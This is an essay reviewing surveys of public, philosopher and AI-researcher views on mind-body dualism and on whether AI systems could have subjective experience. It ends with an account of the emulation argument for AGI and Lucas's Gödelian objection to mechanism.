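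In most of the places Pew Research Center surveyed, at least half of adults said that animals can have spirits or spiritual energies. Many people who believe in something beyond the physical therefore do not think it belongs only to humans. Their view is closer to "animals", the middle answer in *The Fourth Age*, than to the idea that a soul sets people apart.

### Four statements about mind and brain

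*Dualism Persists in the Science of Mind* (Demertzi, Liew and colleagues, 2009) reports whether two groups agreed with the same four statements. The first group was 250 University of Edinburgh students from eight subjects, who filled in a form after a lecture. The second was 1,858 people whom the University of Liège surveyed at public or scientific meetings on consciousness, more than half of them doctors, nurses, psychologists or other health workers. Both are convenience samples, and the people at the meetings were interested enough in consciousness to attend.

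| Statement | Edinburgh students who agreed | Liège respondents who agreed | Odds of agreeing in Liège, religious compared with non-religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the mind and brain are two separate things" | 67% | 42% | 1.8 times |
| "the mind is fundamentally physical" | 36% | Probably 41% | 0.5 times |
| "some spiritual part of us survives after death" | 70% | 40% | 7.9 times |
| "each of us has a soul that is separate from the body" | 65% | 40% | 5.5 times |

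On every statement, most students gave the dualist answer. The Liège respondents were less dualist on the whole. Age may explain some of the difference, since the students were 20 on average and the Liège respondents 41. In the Liège sample, the odds of calling mind and brain separate were about half as high for people over 30 as for younger people.

The table includes the word "probably" because Demertzi and colleagues contradict themselves. In their results, they write that 725 of 1,766 people in Liège, or 41%, *disputed* that the mind is fundamentally physical, but in their discussion they write that a majority did. Their breakdown by profession suggests that the discussion is right. Among the health workers, 578 people disputed the statement, or 57% of those who answered. If only 725 people in the whole sample disputed it, then only 147 of the other 758 did, or 19%. That is unlikely,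 because these other respondents were slightly more dualist than the health workers about souls and about the separateness of mind and brain. If 725 is instead the number who *agreed*, then 61% of the others disputed the statement, much like the health workers. So very probably, 59% of the Liège sample denied that the mind is fundamentally physical.

If so, at least 17% of the Liège respondents denied that the mind is physical but would not say that mind and brain are two separate things. These two answers are compatible, though Demertzi and colleagues attribute the combination to the complexity of the concept of mind, or to understandable confusion about it. A property dualist, who doesn't believe in a separate mental thing, would give both answers. So might someone who thinks of the mind as something the brain does. A dance, for example, is not separate from the dancers, but people would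 hesitate to call it a physical object.

The soul statement and the mind-brain statement also measure rather different beliefs, so belief in a soul is a weak guide to whether someone thinks the mind is separate from the brain. A correlation of 1 means that answers to two statements match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Among the Edinburgh students, belief in a soul had a correlation of 0.77 with belief in survival after death, but only 0.29 with the view that mind and brain are separate. In Liège the figures were 0.52 and 0.33.

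In Liège, religious and non-religious people also differed more about the soul than about the mind and brain. The odds of agreeing that a spiritual part of us survives death (the number who agree divided by the number who disagree) were almost eight times as high for religious people as for non-religious people. The odds of agreeing that mind and brain are separate were less than twice as high. Pew's question about a soul or spirit resembles the statements that depend most on religion, so it is a poor substitute for asking people how they think the mind works.

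About 40% of the medical professionals at these meetings regarded mind and brain as separate, and 36% believed in a separate soul. Some people with medical training who work with the body every day are therefore still dualists. These percentages may not be typical of doctors, however, since a doctor who finds consciousness mysterious has more reason to attend a meeting about it.

### Scales that try to measure dualism

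Four statements can't cover every view of the mind, and psychologists have built longer questionnaires. Keith Stanovich's Dualism Scale (1989) combines a person's responses to 27 statements into a single score for how dualist they are. His sample of American undergraduates was surprisingly dualist. Their scores didn't correlate with how religious they were, but did correlate with belief in extrasensory perception. In Edinburgh, students who believed in God were much more likely to believe in souls, so it again seems to matter whether a survey asks about minds or souls.

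The single score has a serious weakness. As Forstmann and Burgmer point out in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)*, some of Stanovich's statements mix several theories. A believer in an immaterial soul could agree that "Minds are inside brains but are not the same as brains," and so could a property dualist, or even a physicalist who thinks of the mind as the brain's activity rather than the organ itself. The scale would count all three as more dualist.

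Forstmann and Burgmer published their own scale in December 2025. It measures eight positions separately, each with three statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The 1,074 participants came from four studies. The first was of students at a British university, and the next two were of people in Britain and Ireland who joined through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. These are again convenience samples.

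| Position | One of its three statements, after "I believe that" | Average agreement, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | "the mind and body interact through a two-way causal relationship" | 5.00 |
| Non-reductive physicalism | "mental states depend on physical states but cannot be reduced to them" | 4.33 |
| Mystical monism | "everything in the universe is interconnected and part of one ultimate reality" | 4.31 |
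| Neutral monism | "there is a neutral substance that underlies both physical and mental phenomena" | 3.94 |
| Substance dualism | "the mind can survive the death of the physical body" | 3.67 |
| Reductive physicalism | "the mind is nothing but the brain and its functions" | 3.45 |
| Panpsychism | "all physical things have some degree of consciousness" | 3.28 |
| Idealism | "the physical world is a mental construct" | 2.56 |

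The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average these participants leaned slightly against substance dualism and slightly more against the view that the mind is nothing but the brain. The averages don't show what share of participants agreed with either position, or whether the group was divided. Still, the results don't fit the idea that most of the public believes in a separate mind and a minority thinks people are machines.

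Interactionism had the most support. Forstmann and Burgmer define it as a kind of substance dualism, but people can agree with its statements without believing in a non-physical mind. A physicalist who believes that worry raises blood pressure and that coffee improves concentration can agree that mind and body affect each other. In the student sample, scores for interactionism correlated at 0.44 with scores for non-reductive physicalism and at 0.37 with scores for substance dualism. The average of 5.00 for interactionism therefore doesn't show that most people are dualists.

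The same students completed an older scale that distinguishes dualism from emergentism. One of its emergentist statements is that the mind is based on brain activity but "as a whole is more than only the activity of the brain". Average agreement was 4.60 for emergentist statements, 4.10 for dualist statements and 3.84 for statements that identify the mind with brain activity. People who think the mind is more than the brain may therefore mean only that a whole can have properties its parts lack, which many physicalists also think.

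Some participants accepted statements that seem to exclude each other. In the student sample, those who agreed more that the mind is nothing but the brain also tended to agree more that the physical world is a mental construct (the correlation was 0.34). Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that both positions appeal to people who think reality consists of only one kind of thing. Some students may also have tended to agree with whatever they read, which is a familiar problem with questionnaires of this kind.

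Belief in substance dualism and belief in reductive physicalism were negatively correlated among the students, but only moderately (−0.30). *A free will needs a free mind* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2018) had reported a similar result from a shorter set of statements. It found that dualism and physicalism were two separate beliefs, and that many participants held a mixture of both. So if a poll finds that 40% of a group believe in a separate soul, it doesn't follow that 60% are physicalists.

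### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers know what "physicalism" means, so they can answer a question about it directly. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed them in October and November 2020. The target group of 7,685 philosophers included the regular staff of philosophy departments with at least four members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, and philosophers in similar departments elsewhere who publish in English. PhilPapers emailed each of them an invitation and up to two reminders, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

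The question was "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Of those who answered, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 15.9% gave some other answer. Philosophers could choose "agnostic", "too unclear to answer" or "no fact of the matter", or write in another view. They could also assess the two options separately instead of choosing between them. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers concede the common complaint that options across the survey were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

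The result for physicalism depends on how the answers are counted. Leaving out the "other" answers, as Reese left out the undecided readers in Gigaom's poll, raises it from 52% to 62%. Counting everyone who completed the survey, including those who skipped the question or felt insufficiently familiar with it, lowers it to 50%. The organisers also estimated the result if respondents had matched the target group in gender and field of work, which mattered because specialists in metaphysics and epistemology had been especially willing to take part. On that estimate, 48.5% are physicalists and 31% are not. The organisers could not correct for differences that their database didn't record, such as any greater willingness to reply among people with firm views. But no reasonable way of counting comes close to the near-unanimity that Reese reports among his guests.

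Philosophers also answered differently when the wording changed. About a thousand of them answered an optional question on theories of consciousness, and 22% chose dualism, compared with the 32% who rejected physicalism on the main question. Part of the difference may be because those who answered extra questions were not typical of the whole group. But people can also reject physicalism without being dualists. For example, 7.5% chose panpsychism, the view that everything physical has some consciousness.

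The answers about zombies, the copies without experience that physicalists have to rule out, are closer to those on the main question. About 53% ruled zombies out, saying either that they are not coherently conceivable or that they are conceivable but could not exist. Another 24% thought they could exist.

Only 19% of the philosophers were theists, so even if every theist rejected physicalism, about two in five of those who rejected it were not theists. Among the Liège respondents, belief in a soul depended strongly on religion, but many philosophers who think the mind is more than physical have other reasons. The usual one is that a complete physical description of the brain seems to leave out what experience is like, so a questionnaire about souls would miss these philosophers.

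### Whether ordinary people are dualists at all

The psychologist Paul Bloom called human beings "natural born dualists" in 2004. He argues that infants have one set of expectations for physical objects and another for people, so children grow up thinking of bodies and minds as different sorts of thing. In his view, this makes ideas about souls, ghosts and life after death come easily to them, and religions built on a dualism that already existed. The psychologists Michael Barlev and Andrew Shtulman disagree, arguing that belief in spirits does not amount to dualism.

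How people imagine spirits gives some support to Barlev and Shtulman. Ghosts in folklore stand in particular rooms, have recognisable faces and watch the living, so they are more like strange bodies than minds without bodies. People can also learn the doctrine that souls exist as they learn other religious doctrines. They may sincerely affirm it and still think of the people around them as single living beings rather than as pairs of body and mind.

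Demertzi and colleagues side with Bloom and cite an experiment in which children of different ages heard about the death of a mouse. As they describe it, four-year-olds thought that both the mouse's bodily functions and its consciousness continued, while twelve-year-olds thought that only its consciousness did. This supports Bloom less than it first appears to, because the four-year-olds did not separate mind from body, and the dualist pattern appeared only in children old enough to have learned it from adults. Bloom could reply that the older children had learned what death does to a body and kept their original assumption about the mind, so the result fits either account.

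*Determinants of dualism in health science students* (2024) cites research that found some degree of dualistic thinking in different societies, including pre-modern ones. A belief shared by societies with very different religions is unlikely to come from a single doctrine. But nearly all of these societies had some teaching about spirits or the dead, so the pattern doesn't show that children would become dualists without such teaching.

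Two recent studies suggest that the public holds a mixture of views. In *Neurodualism*, Valtonen, Ahn and Cimpian (2021) note that people commonly treat mind and brain as two things that interact, but also know that science attributes everything mental to the brain. The researchers concluded that people reconcile these views through a form of dualism in which the brain affects the mind more than the mind affects the brain.

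*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a survey in which participants answered the same questions about consciousness and, as a control, digestion. One question was whether physical processes are enough to produce it. Participants generally treated digestion as physical, so the wording alone does not explain their mixed answers about consciousness. Those with a stronger belief in an immortal soul gave more non-physicalist answers about consciousness. Both physicalist and non-physicalist views of consciousness therefore seem to be common among ordinary people.

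If Bloom is right, Pew's 83% reflects an intuition that AI researchers probably grew up with too. Those who now call people machines would have had to overcome it, perhaps through their training. If Barlev and Shtulman are right, the 83% may largely reflect religious belief, and a gap between researchers and the public might show only that researchers are less religious. The Liège answers support the religious explanation for statements about souls. They support it much less for the statement about mind and brain, which is closer to what Reese wanted to know, because religious and non-religious people differed only modestly on it.

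### The missing figures for AI researchers

None of these surveys provides a figure for AI researchers, so they supply only one side of Reese's comparison. The nearest group is the 30 computer science students in the Edinburgh sample, but Demertzi and colleagues did not report their answers separately. Across all eight subjects, 82 students denied that mind and brain are separate, and that total could include all 30 computer science students or none. Even a separate result would have been imprecise, because a random sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The only relevant finding is that science students were less likely than humanities students to call the mind non-physical.

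Surveys of scientists' religious beliefs offer indirect evidence about AI researchers' views. According to Demertzi and colleagues, a survey in the early twentieth century found that about 40% of American scientists believed in a personal God and an afterlife, and researchers who repeated it eighty years later found little change. But among members of the National Academy of Sciences, an elite body, only 7% believed in a personal God and 7.9% in an afterlife. If prominent AI researchers resemble those members, few believe in a soul that outlives the body, and a large gap between them and the American public on Pew's question would not be surprising.

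Even if few AI researchers believe in souls, it would not follow that nearly all of them think people are machines. Few philosophers are theists, yet only about half accept physicalism, which is a weaker claim than complete mechanism. AI researchers may well agree with one another more than philosophers do, because they have chosen a field that treats thinking as something a machine might do. To find out, someone would have to ask a random sample of AI researchers the PhilPapers question and Pew's question, with "don't know" as an option.

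## Surveys on whether a machine could have experiences

AI researchers and the public have answered the same questions about whether an AI system could have subjective experience. This issue is separate from whether machines can be intelligent, and resolving it wouldn't settle whether people are machines. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, declared in 2025 that AI is not conscious and never will be, as Fortune (2025) paraphrases him. He could still expect machines to outperform people at any kind of reasoning without contradicting himself. Unless functionalism about experience is true, a system's ability to reason well leaves open whether it feels anything.

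For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 570 AI researchers and 801 US adults for the earliest year in which an AI system would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities. Only 3 of the researchers said that no AI system would ever have intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, but 67 said that none would ever have subjective experience. So at least 64 researchers, or 11%, expected AI systems to become intelligent without ever having subjective experience. The same calculation for the US adults gives at least 18%.

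### Who took part and what they read

Dreksler and colleagues ran their survey in May 2024. They emailed invitations to 10,550 people chosen at random from a list of those who had published in leading machine learning conferences and journals in 2022. About 9,400 of the emails arrived, and 582 people (6.2%) took part. Each participant received the equivalent of $50. The invitation mentioned AI but not subjective experience.

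This is a much better sample than Reese's podcast guests. The survey invited researchers at random, and those who find talk of conscious machines silly couldn't decline for that reason, though they could still give up once they saw the questions. Of the 582 participants, 80 did not finish. But 94% of those invited did not take part, and nobody knows what they would have said. Most participants were academics, many of them doctoral students, and only about one in six worked in industry. The results are therefore a better guide to the views of people who publish on machine learning than to those of staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems.

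The public sample was 825 US adults from Prolific, matched to the US population in sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. About nine in ten had used a generative AI system such as ChatGPT, and 41% used one at least weekly, so they were probably more familiar with AI than most Americans at the time.

Before the main questions, both groups read a definition of subjective experience. To have it is to have one point of view from which one experiences the world, for instance by perceiving things or by feeling pleasure or pain. Under this definition, if an AI system has subjective experience, "there is something it is like to be that AI system". Some respondents then gave probabilities for three fixed dates, while the others gave dates for three fixed probabilities.

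### Similar forecasts

AI researchers and the public gave very similar forecasts. The median (middle) answers from AI researchers were a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed in May 2024, a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Among respondents who named years instead, the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. None of the differences between the groups on these questions was statistically significant after Dreksler and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made, so chance could easily have produced them.

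Within each group, people disagreed widely. A quarter of the researchers put the chance by 2100 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 95% or more. The public was divided in almost the same way.

*AI and Consciousness*, a book by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, appears to treat these medians as shares of researchers. It describes a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100, the same numbers as the median probabilities that Dreksler and colleagues report. A median of 25% means that at least half of the researchers gave a probability of 25% or lower, and it doesn't show how many expected the event. The published quartiles show that between a quarter and a half of the researchers thought AI with subjective experience was more likely than not by 2034, and between a half and three quarters thought so for 2100.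 Schwitzgebel's figures could therefore be close to the true shares by coincidence.

The answers depended more on whether people were asked for probabilities or years than on whether they were researchers or members of the public. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers to compare the two forms of the question at the same dates. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance for 2025 at 18% on average, while the curves for those who named years implied an average of 4%. For 2100, the averages were 66% and 77%, respectively. Researchers and the public differed by at most 4 percentage points at either date when asked the same form of the question.

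People who named years could not answer "never", so someone certain that no AI system would ever have experiences still had to enter a year. Dreksler and colleagues then discarded years of 9999 or later. Both choices probably raised the long-range forecasts.

Earlier in the same survey, when the researchers estimated dates for the eight capacities, 59% said that an AI system would more likely than not have subjective experience by 2034. That is hard to reconcile with their median probability of 25% for the same year. When they gave the dates, they had read only a brief definition, which did not mention pleasure or pain. They could choose only 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or "never", so a researcher who expected the capacity in about 2060 had no accurate answer and may have chosen 2034. Someone could cite this survey to show either that most AI researchers expect machine experience within ten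 years or that at least half of them think it unlikely.

Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents to guess the median probability that AI researchers and the public would give for machine experience by 2034, and both groups guessed too high on average. The researchers guessed 44% for their own field and 53% for the public, when the true medians were 25% and 30%. The public guessed 48% for AI researchers and 44% for itself. The researchers thus expected the public to be more ready than AI researchers to believe in machine experience, the reverse of the gap that Reese describes.

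### Who says never

Researchers and the public did differ on whether an AI system with subjective experience will ever exist. Dreksler and colleagues asked both groups for the probability that none ever will. The median was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public, and the averages were 29% and 37%. This difference was statistically significant. On the earlier item about the eight capacities, 12% of researchers and 24% of the public chose "never" for subjective experience.

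By that measure, 88% of researchers and 76% of the public thought an AI system would more likely than not have subjective experience at some point, a gap of 12 percentage points. In Reese's informal polls, the figures were 97% of his guests and 20% of his audiences, a gap of 77 points. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the difference in wording would have to have a very large effect to hide a gap as large as Reese's.

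The gap between researchers and the public is larger for questions about feelings. Asked about the capacity for positive or negative experiences, such as happiness or pain, 21% of researchers and 47% of the public answered "never". For emotions, the figures were 26% and 52%. These differences of about 25 points are the largest for any of the eight capacities, but only a third the size of Reese's. Many people may find it easier to imagine a machine with a point of view than one that suffers.

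AI researchers, too, are more sceptical about machine suffering than about machine subjective experience. In the survey, 254 of them answered whether AI systems able to experience pain and suffering could "at any point in the future become reality". A third said no. The median probability they gave for such a system by 2100 was 40%, compared with 70% for subjective experience. Those who said no may still think that people are machines, but that only living machines can suffer. Even so, the result does not suggest that nearly all AI researchers think machines could share every feature of human minds.

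People who answer "never" may still think that a machine could have experiences, but expect that nobody will build one because governments will forbid it or some catastrophe will end the research. Among those who considered the statement that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, 41% of the public agreed, compared with 17% of researchers. If some of those who agreed expect society to follow their wishes, part of the gap between the public's and the researchers' "never" answers reflects views about politics rather than the nature of minds.

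The public sample was also more religious. A third of its members described themselves as not at all religious, compared with 61% of the researchers. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant relationship in either group between being religious and forecasting machine experience later, though one might expect it because the Liège survey found that belief in a separate soul depends strongly on religion. Their exploratory analysis tested the year in which people thought the chance of machine experience would reach 50%, not the probability of "never", so it could have missed a link between religion and thinking that machines can never have experiences.

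How often the researchers used generative AI was the only characteristic that predicted their forecasts. The median date for a 50% chance was 2043 among those who used it more than once a day and 2088 among the 27 who had tried it once or twice and stopped. Frequent use may persuade people that machines could soon have experiences, or people who already think so may use AI more.

Gigaom's readers had seemed much less open to the idea. In the poll that Reese read out, only 20% said that computers can be conscious, and 45% did not know. Dreksler and colleagues told unsure respondents to give their best guess, and the question with the "never" option had no "don't know" option. Some of the 76% of the public who chose a date would therefore probably have told Gigaom that they did not know. On average, both groups rated their confidence in their forecasts at a little over 50%, which the survey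 labelled "somewhat confident". Public opinion may also have changed in the years between the polls, when millions of people first talked with chatbots.

### Tasks that might require experience

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether an AI system would need subjective experience to do various tasks at least as well as a skilled person. About 280 researchers and 420 members of the public answered. The table gives the share of each group that thought each task requires subjective experience.

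| Task | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 34% | 56% |
| Make a film that moves the viewer deeply | 30% | 51% |
| Compose music that evokes complex emotions | 27% | 46% |
| Teach | 23% | 38% |
| Help run a political campaign | 20% | 33% |
| Develop an important new scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
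| Pass for a person in an online chat | 21% | 31% |
| Write a best-selling novel | 16% | 26% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

For every task, the public was more likely than the researchers to think that experience is necessary. The groups differed most over judging, therapy and serious literature, and least over science, where the difference was not statistically significant. The tasks with the widest gaps all seem to require understanding what other people feel. Intellectual difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, since producing a major scientific theory is at least as hard as deciding on a fair sentence in court.

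Both groups were also more likely to think that an author needs experiences to write a book about the human condition than to write a best-seller. Among the public, 56% thought so for a book about the human condition and 26% for a best-seller. Among the researchers, the figures were 34% and 16%.

The wording may account for some of this. The book had to make "you" empathise deeply with the characters, and the music had to evoke emotions "for you". A respondent might feel that knowing a machine wrote the music would spoil it, and so answer that the task requires experience, even if they think a machine without experience could produce the same notes. But the item on therapy has no such phrase, and the gap there was one of the widest.

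Someone who thinks that therapy requires subjective experience, and that machines will never have any, must conclude that no machine will ever match a skilled therapist. If AGI has to include such work, they must also conclude that AGI is impossible. Dreksler and colleagues did not report how many people hold both opinions. For most of the tasks, and for all of them among the researchers, fewer than half of the respondents thought that experience was necessary, so most doubts about machine experience would not extend to machine ability.

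A fifth of the researchers thought that passing for a person in an online chat requires experience. If a chatbot without any apparent feelings regularly does so, these researchers must either accept that it has experiences or drop the requirement. Those who drop it cannot treat passing Turing's test as evidence of experience.

### The US public over several years

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, runs the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of representative samples of US adults. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report the results for 2021 to 2023. Over that period, respondents attributed more mental capacities to AI, expressed more moral concern for it, and expected sentient AI to arrive sooner.

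The AIMS survey asked separately when sentient AI, AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive, which is good practice because a respondent can give a different answer for each. But the question began by asking "how many years from now" each would exist, which encourages people who doubt that it ever will to name a number.

Support for banning technologies related to sentience also grew between 2021 and 2023. Dreksler and colleagues contrast this with their own survey, in which such bans did not have majority support. The earlier survey asked about "sentience" and theirs about "subjective experience", and people who associate sentience with suffering may be more anxious to prevent it.

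### Philosophers and other specialists

Surveys that use the word "consciousness" are also hard to interpret because respondents understand the word differently. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents which capacities consciousness requires. Only 53% of the researchers and 51% of the public included subjective experience, although philosophers often treat the two as the same thing. More chose self-awareness, at 79% and 88%. More than half of the public also thought that consciousness requires free will. When these people say that a machine could not be conscious, they may mean that it could not choose freely.

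Philosophers are more likely to share a definition, and the 2020 PhilPapers survey asked them about the consciousness of future AI systems. About 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. Before the survey, *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019) invited users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the result, and the 59 who did so expected about 53%. The remaining 61% of philosophers did not all reject the view, since they did not have to choose a side.

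The 39% is lower than the 52% who accepted or leaned towards physicalism in the same survey. Unless quite different philosophers answered the two questions, some physicalists were unwilling to say that any future AI system will be conscious. They might think that consciousness depends on biology, or they might be unsure. This is further evidence that some people who think the mind is physical do not expect conscious machines.

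Francken and colleagues published a survey of consciousness researchers in 2022. Dreksler and colleagues describe its results as broadly similar to their own, with respondents doubting that present AI systems have experiences but open to the possibility that future ones could.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise. It asked them about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad recruited them partly through their own professional networks and through groups that study the subject. They warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

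This survey is useful mainly because it asked separately whether digital minds are possible in principle and whether anyone will ever create one, two questions that a "never" option combines. The median probability was 90% for the first and only 73% for the second, so these specialists evidently saw a considerable chance that digital minds are possible but will never exist. If AI researchers and the public reason similarly, the share who answer "never" is larger than the share who think machine experience is impossible.

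The specialists' median forecasts were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These are surprisingly close to the AI researchers' forecasts, given that the specialists probably lean towards belief in digital minds. One reason may be that Caviola and Saad set a stricter threshold. They told participants to count only systems whose capacity for welfare (being well or badly off) is at least roughly that of a typical human, which excludes machines with faint or simple experiences. But their definition also includes simulations of brains. Participants considered these the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, though they expected the first digital mind to be based on machine learning.

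Some 89% of the specialists also thought it unlikely that digital minds would arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad caution that this may reflect confidence that AGI is near, combined with uncertainty about digital minds, rather than a firm belief that experience has to come after general intelligence.

### An early canvass of AI researchers

Emerj's *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?* reports an informal survey similar to Reese's polls. The publisher, then called TechEmergence, asked 33 AI researchers, many of them past guests on its interview programme, when they believed "with 90% confidence" that AI would be capable of self-aware consciousness. Eight chose 2036 to 2060 from a list of periods. One respondent saw "no scientific reason why artificial systems could not be conscious", provided that they were complex enough and suitably organised.

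The respondents gave those periods with 90% confidence, so they should be much later than the dates at which the respondents think the chances are even. Among the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, the median year was 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for a 90% chance. The phrase "self-aware consciousness" also combines two capacities, and a researcher might expect a machine to represent itself accurately long before it feels anything. The canvass had 33 hand-picked respondents, so it is weak evidence about the field, but some AI researchers did take the possibility seriously before large language models became popular.

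### The results side by side

The table groups the results by what respondents had to judge. Possibility items are about what could exist, prediction items are about what will exist at some point, and dated items are about what will exist by a particular year.

| Kind of item | Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Dreksler and colleagues | 254 AI researchers | AI that can suffer could become reality: 67% yes, 33% no |
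| Possibility | Caviola and Saad | 67 specialists | Digital minds are possible in principle: median probability 90% |
| Possibility | Gigaom | Readers, mainly business people | Computers can be conscious: 20% yes, 35% no, 45% don't know |
| Prediction, no date | Dreksler and colleagues | AI researchers and US public | AI will never have subjective experience: 12% of researchers, 24% of public |
| Prediction, no date | PhilPapers | Philosophers | Some future AI systems will be conscious: 39% accept or lean towards |
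| Prediction, no date | Caviola and Saad | 67 specialists | Someone will create a digital mind: probability 73% |
| By a date | Dreksler and colleagues | AI researchers and US public | By 2100: median probability 70% for researchers, 60% for public |
| By a date | Caviola and Saad | 67 specialists | By 2100: median probability 65% |
| By a date | Emerj | 33 AI researchers | 8 chose 2036 to 2060, at 90% confidence |
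| Present systems | Dreksler and colleagues | AI researchers and US public | In May 2024: median probability 1% for researchers, 5% for public |

Some results are shares of people and others are probabilities, so the rows do not form a single ranking. For example, the 39% of philosophers cannot be compared directly with the specialists' 73%, because a philosopher who thought the probability was 73% might still have answered "agnostic".

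The answers about present systems also go out of date fastest, because they refer to the AI of May 2024. A respondent who gave 1% then could give a higher figure for a later system without changing their view of what experience is.

None of the surveys asked both AI researchers and the public the same question about whether it is possible for a machine to have experiences. The closest comparison is the share of each group who answered "never", but people could give that answer because they doubted that machines can have experiences or because they doubted that anyone will build such machines. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether systems capable of suffering *could* become reality, which would have avoided part of this problem, but they asked only the researchers.

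## The argument from a mechanical mind to general AI

Reese treats it as obvious that if people are machines, somebody will one day build a mechanical person. Several steps lie between those two claims. The philosopher David Chalmers fills them in with what he calls the emulation argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states it roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
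3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. To emulate a machine is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to approximately reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what others mean by AGI, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Defeaters are anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

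These definitions avoid most of the objections to the word "machine", because a law-governed system need not have a designer or follow a rigid routine. The first premise is compatible with some forms of dualism about consciousness. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to these, still thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but someone who is 90% sure of each premise can infer only that the conclusion is at least 70% likely, because the three 10% doubts could add up to 30%. The conclusion could still be true even if a premise is false. Chalmers offers a second argument for it, which is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. He also thinks that AI might come from machine learning, which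 doesn't require copying a brain.

### Earlier and later versions

In 1950 Turing compared the storage capacity of machines with that of the brain. He cited estimates that the brain can store between 10 billion and a million billion binary digits, leaned towards the lower figures, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion to do well in his test. He believed that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

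Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy et al., 1955) gave the new field its name and its founding assumption. It proposed a two-month study by ten people in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

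The Dartmouth conjecture contains no mention of brains and no claim that people are machines, so some dualists could accept it. But it is a stronger claim than AGI requires, because a machine might learn an ability that nobody can describe. Engineers who train a neural network to recognise faces, for example, don't first write down how people do it.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation, bases his version of the argument on physics. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he writes that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal, meaning that a program on a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, could emulate everything the laws of physics require objects to do, in any desired level of detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program could emulate it too. This argument depends on a very strong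 claim about physics rather than on neuroscience.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of Reese's podcast guests, gave a much shorter version of the argument in June 2025, when the University of Toronto honoured him for his work on AI (Kalvapalle, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he told the audience that the brain is "a biological computer", asked why a digital computer could not do the same things, and concluded that AI could learn anything a person can.

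Sutskever's version starts from a stronger premise than Chalmers's, that the brain is a biological computer. If "biological computer" means a device equivalent to a digital computer, his conclusion follows almost immediately. If it means only an organ that processes information in some way, someone still has to show that a digital computer can do the same. The best-known attempt to prove that it can't comes from mathematical logic.

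### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system consists of a fixed set of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, called theorems. The system is consistent if the rules never yield both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

He constructed a sentence about numbers that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in this system." If the system proved it, the system could also verify that the proof exists, and so prove that the sentence has a proof, which contradicts the sentence. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, and since that is what the sentence states, it is true.

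The philosopher John Lucas used this result against mechanism. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has five steps:

1. A machine has a limited number of parts, so it has a limited number of types of operation and initial assumptions. Someone could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the statements that the machine can produce as true would be the theorems.
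2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce the Gödel sentence of that system as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to any other machine that anyone proposes.

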